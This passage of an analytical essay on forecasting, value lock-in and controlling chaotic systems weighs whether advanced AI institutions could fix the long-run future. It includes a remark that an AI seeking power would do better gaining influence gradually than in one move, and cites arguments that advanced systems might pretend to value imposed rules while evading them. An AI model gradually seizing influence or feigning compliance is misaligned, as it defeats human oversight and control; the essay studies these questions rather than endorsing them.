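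The simplest case is one where adjustment is free, so α is zero. Today's choice then has no effect on tomorrow's costs, and the manager can treat each period separately. If the manager's best guess of θ is μ and the variance of that guess is v, the expected cost is

½[(X − μ)² + v]

The manager does best by setting X equal to μ. The remaining cost is ½v, which depends only on how uncertain the manager is when acting.

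Suppose the manager starts with a variance of 1 for every future period and can buy one of two forecasting services, each with a precision of 3. One forecasts a single period ahead, which gives an expected cost of ½ × 1/(1 + 3), or 0.125, in every period from the next one onwards. The other forecasts three periods ahead, so it does not cover the next two periods, and the expected cost in each is 0.5. From the third period on, the cost is 0.125 with either service. The long-range service is never better, and it would add nothing to a perfect one-period forecast.

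When adjustment is costly, the manager has to look further ahead. Millner and Heyen show that the best choice is a weighted average of last period's output and the expected ideal levels for the present and all future periods. If the manager values each period's costs at 95 per cent of the previous period's, their formula gives these weights:

| Adjustment cost α | Last period's output | Ideal now | One period ahead | Two periods ahead | Three or more ahead |
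|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 39% | 39% | 14% | 5% | 3% |
| 3 | 58% | 19% | 11% | 6% | 7% |

Millner and Heyen consider 3 a fairly large value of α, because the manager would then follow less than a tenth of the variation in the ideal level. Even at that value, periods three or more ahead get only 7 per cent of the weight.

The value of a forecast at each distance depends on more than the weights. Millner and Heyen first value a slightly better forecast at each distance while ignoring the other forecasts the manager will receive. Discounting makes distant forecasts less valuable, but the distant future is more uncertain, so there is more to learn about it, and early warning reduces adjustment costs. For example, if α is 3 and the squared precision of the manager's initial beliefs falls by 10 per cent per period, a small improvement in the forecast ten periods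 ahead is worth about 2.4 times the same improvement one period ahead.

This changes once Millner and Heyen count the later forecasts. To measure what forecasts at each distance are worth, they give the decision-maker a fixed total of precision to divide among them. Most of it goes to forecasts one to four periods ahead, even when the distant future is much more uncertain. Forecasts more than ten periods ahead get very little, even when adjustment is very expensive. A long-range forecast adds little because a good short-range forecast can later correct its errors.

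This is good support for adapting, but it does not show that reshaping works, because the manager's choices don't affect θ or how uncertain it is. Millner and Heyen say their results apply to individuals and firms but less well to large entities whose actions affect the uncertainty around them. They contrast a small country adapting to climate change, which can reasonably take the climate as given, with the whole world cutting emissions, which changes the climate.

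The model also gives some support to Barak and Edelman. The critic is right that a capable agent might not need long-range forecasts, but its rivals might not need them either. If frequent short-range forecasts provide most of the benefit of long-range ones, a superhuman AI's ability to see further ahead gives it less of an advantage over people with good short-term AI.

### When correction comes too late

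Millner and Heyen make an exception for one-shot decisions, such as what to plant. A farmer who sows the wrong crop in spring can't save the harvest with a perfect forecast in August.

A small change to their model shows how much the ability to adjust matters. Suppose the manager can choose any level of output today but can never change it again. The best choice is an average of the expected ideal levels for all periods, with each period counting 5 per cent less than the one before. Periods more than ten ahead carry 57 per cent of the weight, compared with less than 0.1 per cent when the manager could adjust, even with α at 3.

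Mistakes can be even more damaging in real decisions than in the model, where missing the ideal by a given amount always does the same harm and the manager always gets to choose again. A firm that goes bankrupt or an army that loses its only fleet may not get another chance, however good its next forecast is.

Reshaping the surroundings can itself be a one-shot decision, as the idea of darkening the Arctic shows. Around 1961, according to AIP, Soviet scientists began to speculate about spreading soot or dust over the snow and ice, though they were unsure it would be wise. The melting ice would expose darker ground and water, which would absorb more heat, so the ice might not come back after the spreading stopped. That would have made the project cheaper, since nobody would need to spread dust every year, but also harder to undo. A group of American experts warned in 1971 that melting the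 sea ice might succeed and then be hard to reverse. The British climatologist Hubert Lamb thought that scientists should first have a climate forecasting system that had worked for perhaps a hundred years.

Someone who wants to reshape a system on this scale therefore needs long-range forecasts before starting. An agent can reduce the problem by making changes in small, reversible steps or by testing them somewhere less important. One commenter on the pinball essay made the general point that only a fool gets into an avoidable situation that takes genius to handle. Small trials help less when the important effects appear only at full scale, as they might with melting ice.

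An AI system that tried to seize power in a single move would face the same difficulty, because a failed attempt would alert people and might be its last. If it gained influence gradually, it could correct its mistakes and would need much less foresight.

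## The view that a dominant agent could settle the long run

An agent that corrects its mistakes as it goes needs little foresight, as long as it stays in charge and its aims don't change. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could secure both conditions. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. They say that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by such AI and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue almost any goal for at least millions of years.

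This is close to the strongest possible claim for endogenous predictability, because the institution would make the distant future predictable by controlling it. Finnveden and colleagues argue only that such control is feasible and leave open how likely it is.

### Predicting the rules but not the weather

On their definition, a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if there is "notable uncertainty" about its long-run outcome before then and "the uncertainty has been significantly reduced" afterwards. Suppose that four constitutions each have a 25 per cent chance of governing the world in a million years. An event that raises one of them to 97 per cent and lowers the other three to 1 per cent each is a lock-in, and so is human extinction.

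The uncertainty is that of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations. Even this observer treats the weather and the exact DNA of future people as random, so the claim concerns only coarse features of society and is compatible with what chaos theory shows about detailed forecasts. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI and philanthropy, gives the examples of who is in power and which religions or ideologies are dominant. Someone living under a locked-in constitution might know what the law will be in 50,000 years without knowing whether it will rain or what bread will cost next month.

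Coarse features stay predictable only if small disturbances can't grow into large ones. A storm that sinks a fleet can bring down a government, so the institution has to contain such shocks before they threaten its rule, in effect applying feedback control to a whole civilisation.

Lock-in also makes foresight less of an advantage. Once a ruler is secure, anyone can accurately forecast who will rule by assuming that nothing will change. Barak and Edelman doubt that a superhuman AI could forecast far enough ahead to dominate people. The lock-in argument doesn't depend on that ability, because the AI's advantage would come from its power to keep something from changing.

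### Copying a goal without errors

Institutions drift partly because their founders' intentions get lost. Writing preserves some of those intentions, but nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing whole minds instead, which could be emulations of human brains or AI systems that have spent a long time learning from the founders how a rule applies in difficult cases.

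Stored data decays as stray errors flip bits between 0 and 1. The standard remedy is to keep several copies of each bit and regularly reset them all to the majority value. In the forum discussion of *AGI and Lock-In*, which followed the argument's first release in 2022, a commenter named Trammell asked how much extra storage a petabyte of data would need to survive a billion years. Finnveden started from an error rate for ordinary computer memory, about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day, and assumed one reset a day.

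A bit stored once has a 0.4 per cent chance of going a billion years without a flip. With three copies of each bit, about two million of the petabyte's 8 × 10¹⁵ bits would still go wrong. With five, there is a 99.99 per cent chance that none would. To guard against earthquakes and careless staff, Finnveden put all five copies at each of five sites. If each site has a 0.1 per cent chance of an accident on any day, and someone replaces the lost data within a day, there is a 99.96 per cent chance that at least one site is working at all times over the billion years. The scheme needs 25 petabytes of storage for one petabyte of data.

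Trammell wondered whether a civilisation that spent 96 per cent of its storage on backups would lose out to rivals. Finnveden replied that only a few crucial files, such as the minds of the main decision-makers, would need this much protection.

The calculations look sound, but they assume that errors occur independently in each copy and that a working civilisation keeps replacing the hardware. Extra copies don't protect against a flaw that was in the original.

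### Keeping the goal while the machines learn

A governing AI has to learn about a changing world, and learning might change what it wants even if the computer makes no errors. If its goals were stored in a separate file, storing that file reliably would nearly solve the problem. But human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and Finnveden and colleagues think the same may be true of AGI.

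Their main remedy for drift is to reset the AI. When a hard case comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original AI, explains the situation and asks for a judgment. Because the explanation might sway the answer, the institution starts many copies, gives them the evidence in different orders and has them compare their conclusions. It also frequently resets AI systems doing routine work to a state it has tested thoroughly. Systems that need long experience are supervised by systems with less experience, which have had less chance to drift.

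Majority votes deal with drift that is effectively random. If each of five copies has a 1 per cent chance of reaching a corrupted judgment, independently of the others, the chance that at least three do so is about one in 100,000. The benefit shrinks quickly when the copies tend to fail together. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) works out what happens as the number of voters grows without limit, using a model in which a hidden score decides whether each voter errs. For voters that are each wrong 1 per cent of the time, its formula gives these results:

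| Correlation between the voters' hidden scores | Chance that the majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| 0 | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.05% |
| 0.9 | 0.7% |
| 1 | 1% (no gain from voting) |

Current AI models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

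Choosing models that differ from one another reduces errors somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), groups selected for diversity gave fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups on all ten benchmarks, though the largest reduction was 4.3 per hundred questions. An institution trying to preserve one original mind can't easily do this, because copies similar enough to keep the founders' goals are likely to share the original's blind spots.

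Values can also drift in a consistent direction, and voting can't correct a shift that all the voters share. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), language models played people with assigned values in a simulated society. Whichever model the researchers used, the values shifted towards a greater emphasis on survival. Finnveden and colleagues recommend voting only to correct random drift, and rely on testing and supervision for other drift.

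There is some evidence that resets would help. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) compared AI agents with no memories of a user, with neutral memories and with biased memories. Biased memories made every model tested choose worse settings for its tools, while neutral memories did little harm. Wiping the memory would remove that bias, but also anything useful the agent had learned.

A fresh copy can still pick up drift from the record it has to read. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told AI agents to maximise profits in a simulated stock market while using news and messages to pressure them to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, every model except the older GPT-4o-mini kept to its goal. The researchers then gave the other models the record of a GPT-4o-mini agent that had already drifted and had them take over. Several continued to drift, and across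 all the handover tests only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

Newer models may do better, and Finnveden and colleagues would test a system far more thoroughly before trusting it. But a newly started judge that has to learn what its predecessors did is in a similar position, and over a million years it would have many chances to pick up their mistakes.

### Disasters and challengers

Even with its goals secure, the institution has to survive. A local disaster can't destroy it if it keeps copies of everything important around the world. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes threaten humanity mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight for years and kills crops. An AI civilisation could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the dust settled. Biological diseases would not affect it either. The Earth should remain habitable for complex life for another one to two billion years.

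Human opponents pose a different problem because they can look for weaknesses. Finnveden and colleagues suppose that AI does all the work the institution depends on, so nobody can bring it down by striking or by staying home during a coup. Opponents would have to attack it, and the institution could assign an AI to watch each of them.

They estimate the cost from the price of computing. In 2022, $10 an hour rented a machine at least about as powerful as a human brain. Using one such machine to watch each of eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output. If prices fell sixfold per decade, the low end of the historical range they give, the annual cost would fall below $20 trillion after twenty years. AI might also make the world much richer.

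They suspect that far less surveillance would be enough. The institution would mainly need to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, assembling a rival power or leaving to settle unclaimed parts of space. They mainly doubt its computer security, since a single hack might do worldwide damage if power is highly centralised.

### MacAskill's list

The philosopher William MacAskill extends the argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He replies to the worry that the effects of anything people do today, short of causing extinction, will wash out over time. History has been turbulent, but he compares it to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins and then settles. He expects several sources of turbulence to disappear:

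| Development | Source of change that it could remove |
|---|---|
| Institutions run by AGI | Officials who abandon the founders' aims |
| Immortality, digital or biological | The death of rulers |
| Designing new beings | Generations that grow up with different values |
| Precise self-modification | People who change their minds |
| Technological maturity, when little remains to invent | Inventions that upset the balance of power |
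| Global concentration of power | Competition between countries and ideologies |
| A lasting advantage for defenders | Conquest |

The last development could happen without a single ruler. If nobody could ever conquer a defended star system, whoever settled it first could keep it, and the first division of space would shape everything afterwards. MacAskill also expects advanced AI to forecast further ahead, so rulers would make fewer of the mistakes that lead to losing power. Barak and Edelman would dispute this claim about forecasting, but most of the developments listed don't depend on it.

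Much of the list is reshaping, because it removes disturbances at their source. For example, a ruler who never dies has no succession crisis to manage. But the resets and votes are steering, because the institution has to keep applying them.

MacAskill's personal judgment is that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. The typical size of an error in predicting that value is the square root of the variance, so it would fall by only about 18 per cent. Even on his estimate, most of the uncertainty about how good the far future will be would remain at the end of the century.

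### How small the risk has to be

A million years is 10,000 centuries. If an institution has the same chance p of collapsing in each century, its chance of lasting n centuries is

S = (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting S to one half and n to 10,000 gives a p of about 0.007 per cent. Small differences in p matter enormously over such a period:

| Risk of collapse per century | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting a million years |
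|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 37% |
| 0.007% | 99.3% | 50% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 90% |

An institution with a 1 per cent risk of collapse per century would be extremely stable by historical standards. Finnveden and colleagues mention that the Aztec empire lasted about a century and Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" 12 years. But such an institution would have practically no chance of lasting a million years.

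Natural disasters alone could make surviving a million years unlikely. Finnveden and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that nature has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century. At that constant rate, the chance of surviving a million years is 37 per cent, even without wars, coups or drifting AI. The institution therefore has to be considerably hardier than humanity is now, so the argument depends on its independence from sunlight and immunity to disease.

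Nobody could confirm a risk this low by observation. To be 95 per cent confident that it was below 0.007 per cent per century, one would have to watch similar institutions for a combined 40,000 centuries or more without a collapse. The figure has to come from reasoning about the design, and that reasoning could easily be wrong. But doubt about whether the design works doesn't compound over time as a yearly risk does. Someone who gives the design a 50 per cent chance of working, and expects it to be almost perfectly stable if it does, should put its chance of lasting a million years close to 50 per cent.

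Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about storage and defence. They are less sure about alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its designers intend, and about drift, because they can't rule out every source of it. Leaving alien civilisations aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable even for a trillion years.

The risk of losing power can be larger at first if it later falls. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secures its power for ten years, uses them to secure the next twenty, then the next forty, and so on. Seventeen such stages would take it past a million years. To have an even chance of completing them all, it needs about a 96 per cent chance of success at each stage. Because each stage is twice as long as the one before, the risk per century has to fall from about a third in the first stage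 to 0.0006 per cent in the last. A government with a 4 per cent chance of losing power in its first decade might manage this, but only if nothing stops the risk from falling. If a danger it can't reduce, such as an undetected flaw in its AI, carries a risk of 0.1 per cent per century, its chance of lasting a million years is below 0.005 per cent, even if it eliminates every other risk.

### Loyal machines and absent rivals

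The design fails if the AI is disloyal from the beginning. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires only a fairly easy version of alignment. The AI would not need to be smarter than people, and its values would only need to be close to the founders'. It could also be slow and expensive, because the institution could ban any competing AI.

Michael Plant objected in the forum discussion that this clashes with the view, common among people worried about AI, that alignment won't work. Finnveden answered that these people accept that a solution exists and mostly doubt that anyone will find it in time. That is a fair defence of feasibility, but it gives no reason to expect a lock-in that anyone has chosen. If alignment fails, Finnveden and colleagues think the likely result is misaligned AI ruling the world.

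Laws can't easily replace loyal AI. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) points out that if AI enforces the laws, people depend on whether that AI cares about them, and that a constraint built into the AI is already a form of alignment. *Against Coercion* (2026) predicts that advanced systems would treat imposed rules as outside constraints, pretend to value them and look for ways round them. This is an argument, not an experimental finding, but the institution's tests would have to catch that behaviour.

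The institution may also want to replace its AI with something better. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which discusses how the United States could guarantee that its AI won't help it mistreat other countries, notes that people already struggle to steer one AI system reliably. Guarantees that last through many generations of systems would presumably be even harder to make. Making goals permanent would also prevent people from changing them, which they may need to do when something goes wrong.

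When Finnveden and colleagues explain how the institution would suppress rivals, they assume that it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. Their argument doesn't cover how it gained that dominance. The economist Robin Hanson raised this problem with MacAskill's earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022). He argued that immortality doesn't bring dominance, since it is easy to imagine a world of many competing immortals. He thought that only a very sudden leap in one AI's abilities could put a single power in charge, and doubted that this would happen.

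Karnofsky accepts that technology could remove death, generational change and natural disasters as sources of upheaval, but thinks military competition is the source most likely to remain. He adds that the outcome might still be predictable, though bleak, if competition filled the galaxy with whichever beings worked and fought hardest. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of MacAskill's paper, asked whether several immortal institutions with conflicting values would evolve by natural selection. The lasting advantage for defenders that MacAskill describes would prevent this, but he notes that every such advantage so far, from castles to trenches, has been temporary.

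Hanson also doubts that immortality keeps values stable. Firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely, yet their values change, and software "consistently rots". Resetting the AI to an exact copy of the original is a partial answer, because the copy won't have changed. But as the world changes, the copy may be less and less able to understand the cases it has to judge.

### Stability by stopping discovery

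An institution can avoid unfamiliar cases by preventing the developments that would produce them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution sufficiently worried about drift could forbid philosophical inquiry or halt technological progress altogether. They are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth because such stability is compatible with complete stagnation.

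Wei Dai, who writes about the philosophical problems of AI, doubted in the forum discussion that forbidding philosophy would work. In a civilisation devoted to producing as much happiness as possible, for example, an AI might find a convincing argument for a new design that seems to produce twice as much happiness from the same resources. If the argument is wrong but exploits a flaw in reasoning that all the civilisation's AIs share, they would adopt the design and end up pursuing something else. Dai could not see how to build a filter that would block every such argument. Finnveden replied that the institution could be "unreasonably conservative", giving most AIs narrow jobs, a few the task of advancing technology and none any work resembling ethics. Finnveden added that this seemed a bad idea. Dai countered that new technology often raises philosophical questions, such as how to use it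 safely, so an institution might not be able to forbid philosophy and still advance technology.

Riedel pointed out that the paper was mostly about what is technologically feasible. Dai answered that if the only way to achieve lock-in throws away 99 per cent of what the future could be worth, that is more important to know than that lock-in is possible. A ruler who cared only about staying in power might accept that loss, provided that no rival was still inventing things. Stagnation could also limit how long lock-in lasts, because an institution that stops technological progress too early may never be able to leave the Earth before the Sun makes it uninhabitable.

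## What it takes to control a chaotic system

The arguments for steering and for lock-in both assume that an agent can keep an unstable system on course by correcting it repeatedly. Since 1990, physicists and control engineers have worked out fairly precisely when this is possible in simple chaotic systems, and meteorologists have begun to try it on simulated weather.

### Small nudges at the right moment

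In *Controlling Chaos*, Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990) asked what an agent could achieve with small changes to a single setting of a system. They set aside making "some large and possibly costly alteration" to the system, which would be reshaping.

Their method works because a chaotic system typically contains infinitely many regular cycles. A system that started exactly on one of them would follow it forever, but the cycles are unstable, so in practice the system comes close to one, follows it briefly and wanders off. The user picks the cycle with the best performance and waits for the system to come near it. The controller then changes the setting slightly at every pass, so that the next state falls back towards the cycle.

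The logistic map, r·x·(1 − x), shows the arithmetic. With r at 3.9 the map is chaotic, but the value 1 − 1/r, about 0.744, turns into itself at each step. This fixed point is the simplest kind of cycle. Near it, the map multiplies any deviation by 2 − r, or −1.9, so if one value is 0.001 too high, the next will be 0.0019 too low. Raising r by δ raises the next value by x(1 − x)δ, or about 0.19δ. If the present deviation is d, the next one is therefore roughly

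−1.9d + 0.19δ

Setting this to zero gives δ = 10d. To cancel a deviation of 0.001, the controller raises r by 0.01, from 3.90 to 3.91, for one step. The formula is only approximate, so a deviation of about 0.000002 remains for the next correction. Without correction, the original deviation would grow about 300-fold in nine steps, and the value would again vary over its whole range.

A controller that can measure x only to within 0.0001 can still keep x within about 0.0002 of the fixed point by changing r by 0.003 or less. The effort required therefore depends on the size of the ongoing errors and disturbances, and hardly at all on how wildly the system would swing without control.

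A controller limited to small nudges has to wait for the system to come close to the target by itself. If r can change by at most 0.05, the controller can correct only deviations of up to 0.005. The map's values range from about 0.095 to 0.975, so if they fell evenly over that range, one would land close enough about once in 90 steps. Ott and colleagues derived a formula for the average wait in systems with more variables. For the Hénon map, the two-variable system they used as a test case, the formula implies that cutting the largest allowed nudge to a tenth makes the wait about 15 times longer.

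Shinbrot, Ott and colleagues (1992) shortened the wait by using the system's sensitivity to small changes. If errors grow 1.9-fold per step, the effect of a 0.001 nudge can grow to the width of the map's whole range in about eleven steps, so a well-chosen nudge can send the system to its target much sooner than it would arrive by chance.

The method works without the system's equations, because repeated measurements are enough to find the cycles and how quickly the system leaves them. Experimenters used it in the same year to control a physical system and switch it between two of its cycles at will.

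Ott and colleagues point out that chaos can be useful. Small nudges barely change a system with one stable cycle, but in a chaotic system they let an agent choose among many cycles. The agent can choose only cycles that the system already contains, so getting any other behavior requires a larger alteration.

### The information a controller needs

A controller also has to learn about the system's state quickly enough. Suppose errors grow fivefold per step, as they do at each bounce on Heninger's pinball table. If the controller knows only that the ball is in an interval 1 mm wide, one step later that interval is 5 mm wide. An R-bit message can take 2ᴿ values, so a sensor can divide the interval into 2ᴿ pieces and report which one contains the ball.

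If a chaotic system stretches uncertainty fivefold at each step, an interval 1 mm wide becomes 5 mm wide. A controller that receives 2 bits about the state per step can narrow this to 5/4 mm, so the uncertainty still grows 87-fold over 20 steps. With 3 bits, it can narrow the interval to 5/8 mm, and the uncertainty shrinks with each step. To keep the uncertainty from growing, the controller needs an average of at least log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits per step. Seven bits every three steps are just enough, because the system multiplies the uncertainty by 5³ = 125 and the bits divide it by 2⁷ = 128.

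The data-rate theorem generalises this to linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. Each such system has natural directions, and a number called an eigenvalue, λ, gives the factor by which deviations in that direction grow or shrink at each step. To stabilise the system, the controller must receive information at a rate R, in bits per step, such that

R > Σ log₂ |λᵢ|

where the sum includes only the unstable directions, those with |λᵢ| greater than 1. Near the fixed point of the logistic map, log₂ 1.9 is about 0.93, so one yes-or-no answer per step is just enough. A linear system with 100 unstable directions, each growing 1.9-fold, would need about 93 bits per step.

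Kawan and Yüksel (2019), in *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints*, trace the theorem to work by Wong and Brockett and by Baillieul. They caution that it carries over to nonlinear systems near a single point, but almost never to the behaviour of a nonlinear system as a whole. Hagihara and Nair (2012), in *Two Extensions of Topological Feedback Entropy*, explain the general principle that the channel to the controller has to carry information faster than the system generates it. They proved a version for controllers that see only part of the state but can work out the rest by applying a fixed series of test inputs.

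This limit applies to a superhuman controller as much as to a simple one. The theorem holds even for a controller that knows the system's equations perfectly and can do any calculation, so extra intelligence can't make up for missing measurements. It might help an agent find an easier goal, though.

Kawan (2020), in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, shows how much easier a goal can be. Instead of holding a system to one path, the controller only has to keep it inside a region, where it may go on behaving chaotically. The information rate must then be at least

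total instability − the instability that does not lead out of the region

The total is the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents, measured in bits. Kawan subtracts from this total an entropy, which is the rate at which the motion inside the region produces new information.

Suppose a system stretches a region threefold at each step and folds it so that two thirds of the states land back inside and the rest land outside. Holding the system to a single path takes more than log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits per step. The motion that stays inside accounts for log₂ 2, or 1 bit, so the minimum for keeping the system inside is 0.58 bits per step. If the region contains an attractor, a set of states that draws in its neighbours and keeps them, the two terms cancel, and the controller has nothing to do once the system is close to the attractor. An agent that settles for keeping the system inside the region learns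 only that the system will stay within bounds, like Dyson's New Jersey temperatures.

Kawan's result applies only to noiseless systems that change in discrete steps and whose past can be worked out from their present, and it assumes an error-free channel to the controller. The region must also be "uniformly hyperbolic": at every point in it, deviations grow in some directions and shrink in the others, at rates that stay above a fixed minimum. Kawan notes that this property is hard to check and that most systems lack it.

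The formula also gives only a minimum. Kawan proved, under further technical assumptions, that a controller can reach this minimum when the region contains an attractor or when the underlying motion is a single repeating cycle. These are extreme cases, and Kawan had no general method for the ones in between. The result makes it plausible that loose control of a chaotic system can require few measurements, but nobody can use it to calculate how many a day would stabilise an economy.

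### Lapses, delays, weak actuators and many dimensions

Control lapses soon after measurement or action stops, because each correction shrinks the error without reducing the rate at which it grows. If the controller of the logistic map fails when the value is 0.0002 from the fixed point, the deviation passes 0.1 about ten steps later.

A large disturbance can have the same effect as a failure. When Ott and colleagues added random noise to the Hénon map, the controlled system stayed near its fixed point most of the time, but occasionally a disturbance pushed it out of the control's reach. It then wandered chaotically until it happened to return. These excursions are harmless in a mathematical map, but a single one might destroy an aircraft.

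Delay is another difficulty, because in some systems the controller needs at least a full cycle to measure, calculate and act. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, calculated each correction one or more cycles in advance and tested this numerically on the Hénon map. Planning ahead gains time, but the measurement error keeps growing in the meantime. If the error grows 1.9-fold per step, a five-step delay makes it about 25 times larger by the time the correction arrives.

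An actuator, the device that does the pushing, may also be too weak. If deviations grow by a factor g at each step and the strongest possible push moves the system by u, then a full-strength push can stop a deviation from growing only if it is no larger than

u / (g − 1)

With fivefold growth and a maximum push of 1 mm, this limit is 0.25 mm. Even a controller that saw the ball perfectly would lose it from 0.3 mm away, because one step would increase that distance to 1.5 mm and the push could reduce it by only 1 mm, leaving it 0.5 mm away. Small pushes are therefore enough only if the agent corrects deviations while they are still small.

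A chaotic system with many variables can still be controlled if few of its directions are unstable. Directions in which errors shrink need no correction, and in *Controlling Chaotic Dynamic-Systems*, Romeiras, Grebogi and colleagues extended the 1990 method to systems with more dimensions. Each unstable direction adds to the information the controller needs and multiplies the wait for the system to come close enough for control to begin. If chance brings the system close enough in one direction once in 100 steps, it will be close enough in three independent directions at once only about once in a million steps. The targeting method of Shinbrot and colleagues could shorten the wait, but they developed it for systems that behave almost as if they had a single dimension.

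### Simulated weather

The atmosphere combines all these difficulties, and von Neumann's hope of controlling it remains unfulfilled. Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, devised a way to study the problem without intervening in the real weather. In a control simulation experiment, one computer run stands in for nature. The controller has no access to the run's true state, so it takes noisy measurements, makes its own forecasts and adds small nudges to the simulated nature. Many earlier studies had compared a simulation with a nudged copy of itself, which in effect assumed that the controller could forecast perfectly.

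Miyoshi and Sun's toy atmosphere was Lorenz's three-variable model, whose state circles in one of two wings, taking about 75 time steps per loop. Every eight steps, the controller measured all three variables, with a typical error of 1.4 in each. It combined the measurements with three parallel forecasts, which reduced the typical error to 0.32. If any forecast showed a switch to the other wing, the controller nudged the state at each of the next seven steps. It chose the direction by comparing a forecast that switched with one that did not. Nudges in random directions did not work.

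For each combination of settings, Miyoshi and Sun ran 40 trials of 8,000 steps, or about 107 loops. They counted a trial as a success only if the state never changed wings, so ThatsMaths' figure of at least 80 per cent "of the time" is better read as a share of trials. With forecasts four loops ahead and nudges to all three variables, they got these results:

| Size of each nudge | Nudge as a share of the system's own movement per step | Successful trials out of 40 |
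|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 3% | 2 |
| 0.03 | 5% | 39 |
| 0.05 | 9% | 39 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 33 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 29 |
| 0.5 | 124% | 21 |

A nudge of 0.03, about 2 per cent of a typical measurement error, was enough in nearly every trial. Larger nudges did worse. Miyoshi and Sun found that strong nudges made after false alarms did harm, while weak ones did not.

The controller still needed good forecasts. It seldom worked when they reached less than 2.5 loops ahead, probably because a switch takes about 2.3 loops to develop. Precise measurement mattered less. When the controller measured only one variable, its typical error nearly tripled to 0.91, but it still succeeded in all 40 trials with nudges of 0.05.

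Later studies used a model with 40 variables arranged in a ring. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, avoided extreme values with small nudges, although the controller had only partial and imperfect measurements of the state. Sawada (2024), in *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method to explore optimal extreme weather modification*, let the controller measure 20 of the 40 variables and act only when it forecast an extreme about a day ahead. Sawada kept the nudges local by discarding those far from the expected extreme, along with those too small for any real device to deliver.

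Ohtsuka, Okazaki and colleagues (2024), in *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control*, used a weather model to simulate rain from a rising bubble of warm air. They changed the starting conditions in one grid cell at a time, in 3,880 runs that took about four hours on an ordinary computer. From the results they calculated which combination of small changes would cut the rainfall at every point by 10 per cent, and the simulated rainfall came close to that target. The match was worse when they aimed for 20 per cent. They intervened only at the start of the simulation, and their method works only over short periods and for small changes. They assumed that someone could alter the air's temperature or humidity as required, without specifying how.

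The most realistic test so far is on a tropical cyclone. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) simulated an idealised storm over an area of 2,000 by 2,000 km. The controller took measurements every hour and made 100 parallel forecasts one hour ahead. It then removed water vapour from the lowest layer of air wherever this seemed most likely to weaken the storm. It did this for 72 hours to try to raise the storm's central pressure from about 955 to 960 hectopascals.

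Sawada and colleagues tried six settings, from drying almost the whole area around the storm to drying only a few chosen spots. Five of them substantially reduced the storm's strongest winds, but the one with the fewest spots failed. In the successful runs with small interventions, the controller concentrated on air about 250 km from the centre and moved its target as the storm developed. Each intervention could cover less than 1,000 km². An earlier study had concluded that cooling the sea to weaken cyclones was infeasible because it would involve around 100,000 km².

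The controller's changes were small only in relative terms. It removed about half a gram of water from each kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres, which over 1,000 km² comes to nearly 300,000 tonnes in an hour. Sawada and colleagues estimate that this equals a quarter to a half of the evaporation from the sea surface. They suggest that a thin chemical film on the water might reduce evaporation by that much, since such films have cut it by up to half in ideal conditions, but nobody knows how one would perform in the open ocean under a storm. Moving the film to a new place every hour would also be difficult.

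Conditions in the simulation also favored the controller. It had measurements of wind, temperature and humidity every 10 km throughout the storm, with very small errors, and its forecasts came from the same model that produced the storm. Sawada and colleagues did not estimate how often the method would succeed, and they stress that they have not shown that anyone can control a real cyclone.

Nobody has yet controlled real severe weather, according to Ohtsuka and colleagues. Japan's Moonshot research programme aims to find ways of making heavy rain less intense by 2050. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) is one of several proposals to divert dangerous weather with small, well-timed pushes. It calls the idea "Weather Jiu-Jitsu" and tests it on a toy model. One obstacle is computing, as the paper concedes that searching a full model of the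 atmosphere for the best push is impractical.

*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) avoids much of the computation by testing interventions in AI weather models, which run much faster. But recent AI weather models have failed to reproduce the rapid early growth of very small errors, and this growth makes small nudges powerful. Success in such a model is therefore weak evidence that an intervention would work in the atmosphere. A more capable AI could probably speed up the search for good nudges, but avoiding the need to move 300,000 tonnes of water would be much harder.

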